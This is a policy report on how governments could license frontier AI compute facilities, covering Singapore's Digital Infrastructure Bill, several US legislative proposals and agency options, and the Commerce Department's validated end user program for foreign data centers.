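# Conditions a government license to operate a frontier compute facility could impose

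## What a license for a compute facility would do

A frontier compute facility is a data center, or a group of linked data centers, with enough AI chips to train or run the most capable AI models. A company would need a government license to operate one legally, and would have to meet certain conditions to keep it. Proposed conditions cover security, customer checks, record-keeping, inspections, a working shutdown mechanism and the character of the owners. Governments already license nuclear reactors and banks in much the same way.

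### Inside a facility

The basic unit is the rack, a cabinet full of chips. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each rack at the company's Fairwater site near Atlanta holds up to 72 Nvidia chips and draws about 140 kilowatts, roughly what a hundred American homes use. Liquid flows past the chips in a closed loop and carries the heat to a chiller plant. At 140 kilowatts per rack, a site with 600 megawatts for its computers can power more than 4,000 racks.

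Racks working separately would be of little use for training a large model, so a fast internal network connects every chip to every other, letting hundreds of thousands of them act as one machine. Distance matters enough that Microsoft built Fairwater two stories high to shorten the cables.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest in late 2026. Its computers draw 1,246 megawatts, excluding cooling. Its chips have the computing power of about 1,475,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of comparison. The leading sites had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in mid-2024, and by Epoch AI's count the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The number of physical chips is smaller because newer chips are faster. For example,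 the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, rated at just over a million H100-equivalents, had 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips and some of an earlier type on November 1, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

Several companies can share one site. A building owner holds the land and the shell, an operator runs the facility, and a cloud customer rents computing there. An AI developer, often the same company as the customer, uses that computing to train or serve a model. At Abilene, Crusoe is the builder and Oracle's cloud service runs on the campus (Crusoe, 2025). Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

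A license needs a named holder, but a compute facility can have more than one operator, since one company can run the buildings, power and cooling while another runs the computers. OpenAI's spokesperson described Oracle as in charge of sourcing and operating the supercomputer, Data Center Dynamics reported, while Epoch AI treats Oracle as the chip owner and not the facility operator. Both descriptions can be right, so at a site like Abilene, a rule about door locks and a rule about customer records might have to bind different companies.

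Owners also rent computing capacity to rivals. SpaceXAI develops its own models and owns the chips at Colossus 1, an older Memphis site, but Anthropic signed up for all of the site's capacity in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

### Ban, application, conditions, supervision

Licensing starts with a general ban on running a facility above a certain size without permission. A company applies and shows that it can meet the requirements. If the agency is satisfied, it grants permission with conditions attached. It then supervises the company and can tighten the conditions, impose penalties or withdraw the permission.

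The ban on unlicensed operation makes the other steps enforceable. An agency can stop an unlicensed site without proving that it has harmed anyone, because operating without a license is itself the offense. The operator also has to show that its security works before it switches the site on, rather than explain a failure afterwards.

The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), a recent example of how licensing provisions are drafted, has separate clauses for a license's form and duration, its conditions, limits on transferring it, directions, emergency measures, suspension or revocation, and the agency's power to obtain information.

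Registration is much weaker than a license. A company must tell the government that a facility exists, but needs no permission to run it. The United States briefly had such a requirement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2023 executive order that required reports on computing clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal networking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene alone can now perform about 2 × 10^21 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, which is about twenty times the old reporting threshold. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer such reporting, but concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to hide something.

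A newer American bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would create another reporting duty, this one for environmental purposes. AI data centers above 50 megawatts would have to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). This duty would not require operators to secure their model weights.

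Voluntary standards bind only the companies that adopt them, and a company can drop them when they become expensive. Other standards are mandatory only for certain work. For example, cloud companies that host US federal systems must meet the requirements of FedRAMP, a government security program, but a company that does no federal work can ignore them.

Every large site must obtain some building and environmental permits. These determine whether a structure may stand in a given place, how much its generators may pollute, and whether its wiring is safe. They do not regulate who uses the chips or for what, and a building permit imposes few requirements once the building is finished.

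### Whether any government requires one

Singapore has come closest to licensing frontier compute facilities. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that a data center whose computing equipment needs at least 10 megawatts will require a license that imposes duties on physical security, cybersecurity, disaster recovery and incident reporting. A second license, for sites of 3 megawatts or more, covers energy efficiency. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need the first license. The regulator can fine a firm up to S$1 million or 10 percent of its Singapore turnover. In October, officials were still working out the detailed requirements.

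Legally, this is a license to operate a compute facility, but its purpose is to keep banks and shops online and to save electricity. The duties Lee lists do not include protecting model weights, checking what a customer trains or obeying an order to halt a model. The July draft limited the 10-megawatt license to data centers that serve other businesses, according to Singapore Law Watch. If that wording is in the final text, an AI developer running a site only for its own models might not need the license.

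As of December 2026, the United States has only draft proposals for licensing the operation of frontier compute facilities. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), so those duties depend on the model rather than the site. Australia has proposed mandatory rules for large data centers, but Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) lists their subjects as power, grid connection, energy efficiency and water. This evidence doesn't rule out a license aimed at AI risk in another country, and China is the obvious place to look.

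### The harms, and a condition for each

A license aimed at AI risk would have to address harms that Singapore's rules mostly don't cover. One is the theft of a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

| Harm | Matching license condition |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Physical, cyber and personnel security to a fixed standard |
| Hidden or barred customers | Customer verification (checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the computing for), with usage records open to inspectors |
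| Sabotage | Background checks, protected power and cooling, incident reports, recovery plans |
| An AI system that someone must stop | A tested shutdown and a duty to obey a halt order, meaning a binding government instruction to stop some or all computing |

Fitness tests for owners and managers support all the other conditions in the table, since a dishonest operator can defeat any of them from inside. Fines and the threat of losing the license also support them all.

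A license could impose the duties that *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes for companies that supply computing: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. The paper compares these companies to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. It also proposes that the duties cover internal use, because a developer that owns its chips could otherwise avoid them by claiming to have no customers.

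Heim and colleagues concluded that an operator can probably tell from billing and hardware data whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the operator cannot tell what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It therefore seems workable for a license to require operators to report very large training runs, but not to vouch for customers' models, at least with the methods available in 2024.

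License conditions could do more against sabotage by insiders than against military attacks. *Securing the Stack* (2026), by the think tank American Security Project, describes Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026, as the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centers. A license condition could not stop such a strike, but it could require backup capacity elsewhere. Breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as those by outsiders, according to industry surveys, yet no US federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers. No federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on one, either. The American Security Project wants federal security baselines for these sites. Congress could impose those without a license, so the threat is a reason to have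 security rules, but not necessarily to make them license conditions.

### Why regulate the site

The general case for governing AI through its hardware got its standard statement from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and send anywhere. Chips are physical objects, and the paper picks out four properties that follow from that or accompany it:

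- Large clusters are detectable, because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of power.
- Access is excludable: an owner can keep a particular user off a chip.
- Computing power is quantifiable, so a rule can set a threshold.
- A small number of companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

A government could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer computing toward uses it favors, or to enforce rules. The paper surveyed options without endorsing any, and its many authors disagreed about which were desirable.

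The claim about detectability has held up fairly well over the past two years. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power capacity, from outside and without legal powers. Its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

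A facility's chips are much harder to observe from outside than its power supply. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its entry for a Huawei site at Wuhu, in China. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but its computing estimate fell by almost half, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, because the group had changed its view of which chips were inside. Satellite images can show the building, but counting the chips and learning who uses them requires records or a visit. A license could require the operator to hand over records and allow visits.

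Big sites are also slow to build and hard to move. The Abilene site took 29 months from the first land clearing to its estimated completion and cost about $31 billion, by Epoch AI's figures. An owner can move the chips elsewhere but not a gigawatt substation, and so has good reason to take a threat of closure seriously.

### Doubts

The most technical objection is that training can be distributed across several sites. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job." A license can handle this case by counting linked sites together, since each is enormous and belongs to a known company. The harder case is many small sites under different owners or in different countries, each below the threshold. Epoch AI finds data centers under 100 megawatts harder to spot, and they add up to a significant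 amount of power.

Any computing threshold for a license becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability, so a model that requires a licensed site this year may need only an unlicensed one later. Sastry and colleagues accepted this, and added that some narrow models could be dangerous even with very little computing. A license on large sites would therefore cover the newest and most capable general models, and give governments time to prepare for the rest.

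Licensing could also cost a country investment. During Singapore's debate, members of parliament asked whether the new rules would drive investment to neighboring countries, though they all supported the bill. Companies may already choose locations to avoid much smaller regulatory hurdles. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the facility's owner put its gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it.

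The objection about state power is harder to address. An agency that decides who may run a hundred or so sites has influence over the whole AI industry. It could reward friends, punish critics or leak commercial secrets, and inspecting customers' computing threatens their privacy. Sastry and colleagues listed concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls periodically and building in procedural safeguards. Singapore's bill includes a modest procedural safeguard, requiring the regulator to let a company make its case before ordering a financial penalty.

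## American proposals to license compute facilities, and the agencies they would put in charge

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit in Washington, published a complete draft law that would have required a federal permit for the hardware behind the most advanced AI systems. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also covers hardware monitoring, a new agency and emergency powers. According to the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Politico Pro reported that the draft had no congressional sponsor when it came out.

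### A permit for a specific set of machines

The act sorted AI systems by risk. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP started in the lowest tier, which had no restrictions. The act required permits starting at the "high-concern" tier, which covered systems that could pose major security risks or were at or near the frontier of AI development. A company working with one of these systems needed separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model weights and deployment.

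Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the text clause by clause in *RTFB*. By his account, the permit covered one specific collection of hardware, and an owner who wanted to add to it or change it substantially had to apply again. He thought this made sense if routine changes were approved quickly and cheaply. The operator of a site as slow to build as Abilene would have to seek approval for the whole plan at the outset or go back to the agency with each new batch of chips. The agency would always know which machines it had approved.

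The agency would score each applicant. For hardware, it would consider the company's plans for checking and controlling its customers, for cybersecurity and for preventing physical theft. It would also consider general factors, such as liability insurance, incident reporting and the applicant's resources and reputation. It could require outside audits, limits on computing use or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. If it left out a precaution on the act's list, it would have to explain why.

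Three judges, drawn at random, would decide each application within 60 days with help from private technical experts. They could attach conditions or ask for revisions. A company that lost could go to an appeals board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because it gave companies several chances to overturn a refusal when a wrong approval would be the worse mistake. Jules Robins, another reader whose comments he published, thought the design was more balanced and praised a provision that gave a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge its head for being too lax.

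Knowingly violating a permit's conditions was a felony, as was training a system after being refused a permit, and Mowshowitz puts the prison terms at 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying was only a misdemeanor, with a term of six months to a year. A developer planning to ignore the agency would therefore have faced a lighter penalty by not applying, which weakens the ban on unlicensed activity that the scheme depends on.

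### Scores or fixed rules

Mowshowitz supported much of the act but objected to the scoring. He wanted "a well-defined set of safety and security requirements" that a company could read in advance and meet. Under a score that counts reputation, a company could follow every rule and still be denied a permit. He worried that officials could use this to shut out newcomers or an owner they disliked, and gave Elon Musk as an example.

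The drafters wanted the agency to have flexibility because, in the act's words, the technical landscape was "rapidly changing and highly sensitive." They expected the agency to build expertise quickly and authorized it to judge which safety measures were necessary. They also tried to protect its decisions from the courts by stating in the act that Congress intended to give it this authority. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court can strike down an agency's rule on a matter of great economic or political importance unless Congress clearly authorized the rule.

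Another clause let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected if the agency changed one important threshold or penalty by 20 percent. For example, if Congress rejected a licensing threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second, the agency could reissue the rule with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^20. Mowshowitz wanted this clause removed.

Mowshowitz conceded that some companies will hire lawyers to find a way around fixed rules, so the rules must be stricter overall to give the same protection. This argument for discretion is stronger for AI models than for buildings, since the right safety tests for models are still in dispute. Security engineers can specify a locked cage, an identity check or an inventory of chips fairly exactly, and an agency can update the specification every year. Mowshowitz called the three hardware criteria good, provided the agency applied them objectively and with thresholds.

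The center's next draft was closer to that approach. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced that its Responsible AI Act of 2025 included minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks at AI data centers. The act would exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. For the rest, independent auditors would examine a system's safeguards, and a federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit. The center's *Model Legislation* (2025) acknowledges that the act was more ambitious than anything under discussion in Congress in mid-2025, and invites lawmakers to split off a small part of it. The data center standards would be a natural choice because they would make sense without the audits and deployment permits.

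### A license for operators, and a bill with only a register

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes requiring a "compute license" for cloud companies and data centers operating above 10^17 FLOP per second. Licensees would have to track their hardware and verify their customers. An AI developer would need a different license to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. A third license would cover applications built on a licensed model.

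Separate licenses suit sites where one company runs the machines and another trains the model, because the operator cannot vouch for its customer's safety tests. Under ControlAI's scheme, the operator would be responsible for the hardware and the developer for the model.

ControlAI's brief is an outline rather than a draft law. It gives no deadline for a decision and no penalty for running a site without a license. The compute license itself would not require operators to protect model weights from theft, although the regulator could set general standards for cybersecurity, physical security and insider threats.

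In December 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced a more limited bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). It covered data centers with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Instead of obtaining a license, owners would have registered by reporting their names and each site's location to a new office in the Commerce Department.

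Failing to file a report, like breaking any other provision, could have brought a fine of up to $1 million a day. Over a full year, the maximum would be $365 million, a little over 1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates the Abilene site cost.

S.5616 would have placed most of its duties on other companies. It would have required chip sellers and cloud providers to verify foreign customers, including their ultimate owners and where they would use the product, and developers to meet cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights. The Commerce office could also have blocked the release of a model that posed a serious chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk if the developer had not done enough to reduce it. The government would have had more control over a model's release than over the site that trained it. The bill never became law, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation,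 lists it as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

### How far apart the thresholds are

An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the two thresholds convert easily into numbers of chips:

- ControlAI: 10^17 ÷ 10^15 = 100 chips
- S.5616: 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

The figures depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Chips run faster at lower precision, and counting at the faster rate reduces the figures to about 50 and 50,000 chips.

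ControlAI's threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second is very low for a frontier compute facility. A single 72-chip rack of the kind in Microsoft's Fairwater site exceeds it, because each chip is more than twice as fast as an H100. The license would cover many university and company clusters that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. ControlAI would require a separate training license starting at 10^25 FLOP, and a run of that size would take a cluster exactly at the facility threshold 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, even if its chips always ran at their theoretical maximum speed.

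Such a low threshold would make the regulator process applications from many operators who present little risk, leaving less time for the few who matter most. The best argument for it is that a developer could spread training over many small sites, but registration would be an easier way to keep track of those sites.

The threshold in S.5616 fits its purpose better. A site at 10^20 operations per second could in theory finish a run of 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold for a frontier model, in less than 12 days. Colossus 2 is almost 15 times that size. As sites grow, a fixed threshold would cover more of them every year. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every two years, but it included no such requirement for data centers.

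Its definition also required the machines to be "physically co-located." Linked but distant sites, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta and Wisconsin, would have counted separately. A company could therefore have stayed below the threshold by splitting a cluster between two distant sites.

### Two bills from 2026

Two more recent Senate bills would regulate data centers without licensing them. Senator Mark Warner introduced one of them, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054), in July 2026. It would apply to any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it runs AI. Operators would have to report on water, electricity, emissions and backup power every year, starting with estimates 180 days before opening. The reports would go to the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, or to the state if it chose to collect them.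 Fines would reach $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for deliberate failures or false reports. The bill would also withdraw a tax break from AI data centers that lack a green-building certificate.

The information collected under the bill would not show which chips a site has or who uses them, but a licensing law could copy two of the bill's provisions. The first would let officials request the same information from the site's electric and water utilities, so they could check the operator's reports independently. The second would override confidentiality agreements that prevent a company from disclosing what the law requires.

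Publication is a bigger problem. The two federal agencies would post the reports online, including how much backup fuel and power a site has, which would help anyone planning to sabotage it. The bill allows national security exemptions only for data centers that serve the federal government. A license would need separate rules for what the operator reports to the agency and what the agency publishes.

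Another weakness, according to the law firm King & Spalding, is that the bill does not specify which federal agency would collect the fines in states that choose not to enforce the rules themselves. The firm's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) also judged Warner's proposals unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more drastic bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S.4214), in March 2026. It would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers but let existing sites keep operating. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, protect jobs and electricity bills, and let affected communities reject new sites. The list does not include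 site security or customer checks.

The moratorium would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," as well as sites above 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. A Fairwater rack draws seven times that 20-kilowatt threshold. Inspectors can check these physical features without access to anyone's code. The bill counts "otherwise connected" sites under common control as one data center, so it might treat Microsoft's linked sites as a single facility. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, conduct inspections and make future permits depend on compliance, which are some of the powers a licensing agency would need.

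The table compares these four proposals. It omits the Center for AI Policy's 2024 permit because that permit depended on the AI system rather than the size of the site. For the two bills that use megawatts, the chip estimates assume that a site gets as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. These estimates are upper limits because cooling also uses power.

| Proposal | Threshold | Equivalent in H100 chips | Main effect on the site |
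|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 10^17 FLOP per second | About 100 | License, hardware tracking and customer checks |
| S.4214 | 20 megawatts, with dense or liquid-cooled racks | Up to about 24,000 | No new construction or upgrades |
| S.5054 | 25 megawatts | Up to about 30,000 | Public reports on power and water |
| S.5616 | 10^20 operations per second | About 100,000 | Report of location and owner |

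### A new agency or an existing one

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head with the Senate's consent. To compete with AI companies for staff, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base pay in many positions. But nobody who had worked at a frontier AI company in the previous three years could hold a senior post. Mowshowitz shared the concern about conflicts of interest but feared the rule was too harsh because it would exclude many of the people who know how these facilities work.

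Mowshowitz also showed the draft to an acquaintance experienced in getting political causes through government, who thought the act was well drafted but that creating a new agency was its most serious mistake. An existing department already has managers, lawyers and enforcement staff, while a new agency must hire them before it can process its first application. Mowshowitz saw advantages in a new agency's speed, distinct culture and appeal to talented staff, and left the question open.

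Among existing departments, Commerce has the most relevant experience. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on advanced chips. In 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would have required companies to report large computing clusters. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) urged the bureau to add a registry of chips. Commerce also houses the government's main AI testing center, which began as the US AI Safety Institute.

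The Commerce Department also has useful legal powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* places export regulations among the most promising existing authorities for addressing AI risks, along with the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers. It ranks the Atomic Energy Act and the review of foreign investments lower. None of these authorities is a general power to license domestic data centers, so Commerce would need a new law to do that. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise hold that an agency's authority must come from Congress.

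S.5616 would have created a Commerce-led office with a budget of $50 million and up to 50 specialists hired outside normal civil service rules. At least eight other government bodies, including the National Security Agency, would each have lent it one or more employees for at least a year. Those resources might be enough to keep a list of sites and review a few models, but they seem insufficient for licensing, because each large American site would need an initial review and then regular inspections.

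Commerce's AI center may not be a stable base for this work, either. According to the Cato Institute, a House draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make all its provisions on the center expire after three years. An office guaranteed for only three years could hardly supervise sites that operate for much longer. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would also license private auditors to check developers' safety practices, but would only commission studies on data center security.

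The Energy Department understands large power loads, and it oversees the security of the country's nuclear weapons program through the National Nuclear Security Administration. But under both 2026 bills, it would mainly collect data on electricity and the environment. Homeland Security's strength is its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which S.5616 assigned to set standards for protecting model weights. The department has less experience with chips and their buyers.

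ControlAI prefers an independent regulator but accepts that Congress might choose Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a coordinating committee of several departments. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US companies. Commerce seems the most practical choice to issue licenses, with Homeland Security writing the cybersecurity standards. Both departments would need many more technical staff.

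### Commissioners the president can fire

The main argument against putting a cabinet department in charge is that it answers to the president, which makes political misuse of licenses easier. To avoid this, ControlAI proposes a commission similar to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its members would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from license holders could fund the commission.

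The Supreme Court greatly weakened this solution on June 29, 2026. Federal law had allowed the president to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld it (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officers who exercise it (DLA Piper, 2026). In the majority's view, this removal power keeps officials accountable to voters through the president.

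Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices created by Congress, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, may not hold executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In a separate, narrow ruling the same day, the Court found that the administration had fired a Federal Reserve official without letting her argue her case, the National Constitution Center reported. A commission that grants licenses, fines companies and orders shutdowns is much more like the FTC than a central bank, so the president could probably fire its members at will.

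A limit on each party's seats would give little protection by itself. The FTC typically had three members from the president's party and two from the other. President Trump fired both Democrats in March 2025, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Justice Elena Kagan warned that such removals could end the agencies' bipartisanship. A president could also fire the other party's members of an AI commission and leave their seats empty.

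The ruling therefore removes most of the advantage a commission had over an office in Commerce. It also strengthens the case for fixed rules, because a score for "reputation" is an obvious way to apply political pressure if the president can dismiss whoever awards the points. Congress could limit the danger by writing clear requirements and deadlines into the law, making the agency explain each refusal in writing, and letting applicants appeal to a court.

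### An industry body

Leading AI companies have instead suggested that an industry body oversee safety standards for frontier development. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry, according to reports cited by the law firm King & Spalding.

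Such a body could pay market salaries and recruit engineers directly from AI companies, which would solve the staffing problem better than any of the government options. But it would depend on the companies it regulates, and the largest of them could shape its rules to suit themselves or to burden smaller rivals. It would also start with no legal powers, and AI companies could leave unless a law required them to belong. FINRA can enforce its rules because federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

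A body for AI developers might also leave out companies that operate compute facilities. It would include OpenAI but not necessarily Oracle or Crusoe, OpenAI's partners at Abilene. To cover such a site, Congress would have to require operators to join as well, and give a government agency the power to close the facilities of those that refused.

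## How the United States approves foreign data centers to receive advanced chips

The United States has come closest to licensing AI data centers through an export program for sites in other countries. On October 2, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Data Center Validated End User program. An approved data center could receive advanced American chips without a separate export license for each sale. In return, its operator had to disclose its ownership, customers and security arrangements, report to BIS twice a year and accept inspections.

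### One approval instead of many licenses

A company that wants to ship advanced AI chips to a restricted country normally applies for a license, and BIS reviews that particular export. Under the validated end user program, BIS examines the buyer in advance instead. BIS had run the program since 2007 for companies in China and India. In 2024, it extended the program to data centers in any country where chip exports needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China (Federal Register, 2024). According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a data center would meet strict requirements up front, and exporters would no longer need multiple licenses to supply it.

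BIS approved specific sites, so an operator could not move its chips to another building in the same country unless BIS had approved that building too. Sending them to a third country required separate permission.

The program was voluntary, unlike a true facility license. An operator that was not approved could still run its data center and receive chips under ordinary export licenses.

A committee of officials from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments, chaired by Commerce, made the decisions. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, approving a data center took a unanimous vote, so a single department could block an approval, but removing one took only a majority. Mowshowitz found this kind of caution missing from the Center for AI Policy's draft act.

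The committee considered an operator's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse of its computers, its relationships with other companies and the strength of the host country's export controls. The Federal Register rule set no threshold for approval, so the committee had wide discretion and applicants could not know in advance whether their security was good enough. BIS would send a successful applicant a letter listing the equipment it could receive and conditions suited to the risks. For example, the operator might have to keep out staff who worked for countries of concern, or limit how much computing it supplied to those countries' companies.

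### What an applicant had to disclose

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* listed what an application had to contain. The first part covered the company's structure, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with a government or military. The applicant also had to list the controlled items it wanted, their intended uses and the address where it would use them. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement agreeing to the program's rules, including on-site reviews by US officials.

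A second part applied only to data centers:

| Subject | What the applicant had to supply |
|---|---|
| Equipment | The controlled items the site required, and why |
| Foreign ties | Relationships with governments or militaries of arms-embargoed countries or Macau, and with companies on US restricted lists |
| Physical and logical security | Protections at each location, such as round-the-clock monitoring and cybersecurity |
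| Employee access | Rules for who could enter the site or log in to its systems |
| Customers | A list of current and potential customers |
| Information security | Plans for cybersecurity, logging, personnel and incidents, the computing needed for each use, and identity checks on cloud tenants |
| Network and suppliers | The network's design, its service providers and a plan to limit Chinese equipment |
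| Export compliance | Staff training and internal procedures |

The estimate of computing needed for each use would be especially useful to a licensing agency. If an operator asked for 10,000 chips but its stated uses needed only 2,000, officials could ask about the other 8,000. They could also compare the estimate with the operator's later reports.

BIS originally required every data center applicant to supply a list of its customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented disclosure. In January 2025 it limited the requirement to operators applying for approval in a single country. Large cloud companies seeking broader approval no longer had to supply a list, probably because theirs would be very long and soon out of date.

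Single-country applicants also had to explain how they could verify that their chips had not left the country. The supplement suggested measuring ping times, the time a signal takes to travel from a nearby secure server to the machine and back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means that the machine is at most 100 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can only make the machine seem farther away. The method still requires proof that the right chip is answering, because another computer nearby could reply in its place.

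### Duties after approval

An approved operator had to send BIS a report every January and July. The report covered the site's inventory of controlled equipment, when each item arrived and who received it, how the site used its computing, and what each current customer used. Companies that re-exported chips to the site from third countries had to report the quantity and value of those shipments. BIS could compare their figures for these chips with the operator's, which made it harder for the operator to hide missing hardware.

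BIS would review records periodically and could inspect them on site. The Federal Register rule also treated everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact, so the operator had to promptly report any important change, presumably including a new owner or a weaker security plan.

The committee also considered whether the host country's government had assured the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely. An operator could not give these assurances itself, so the host government had to approach the Commerce and State departments. A well-run data center could therefore fail to get approval because of poor relations between the two governments.

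BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an approval. The rule gave no exhaustive list of grounds, but breaking the conditions was the obvious one. BIS has already removed companies from the older list of validated end users. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published in September, removed three that ran chip plants for Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. The removals took effect after 120 days. That delay gives a factory time to apply for ordinary licenses, but it would be far too long for a data center that was leaking model weights.

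If BIS stopped requiring an export license for a type of chip in a given country, the conditions attached to those chips also lapsed. This provision would be a serious flaw in a facility license, because loosening trade policy could end a site's security duties even if the site had become no safer.

### Stricter conditions in the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, BIS replaced much of this discretion with fixed requirements. Its AI Diffusion rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and split the data center program in two. A "universal" validated end user, headquartered in the United States or a close ally, could build in most of the world under one approval, while a "national" one needed approval for each country. According to the Census Bureau's notice *New BIS License Types C76*, the national version was for data center operators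 that owned their computing capacity. At Abilene, that description would fit Oracle rather than Crusoe.

The conditions in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* were much more like those of a facility license. Data centers had to meet the requirements for FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal cloud security program, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Physical requirements included server core areas without windows and, at each site, either roving guards at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

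Operators also had to store the weights of the most advanced models on machines that held no other organization's data. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the threshold is a sustained rate of about 63 kilobytes per second.

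Twice a year, a company had to account for its chips at each facility, including any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. It had to keep records for five years and tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement. The penalties included losing its approval in one country or worldwide, and being refused chips or export licenses.

A universal validated end user could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies needed special permission to train the most advanced models outside the allied group.

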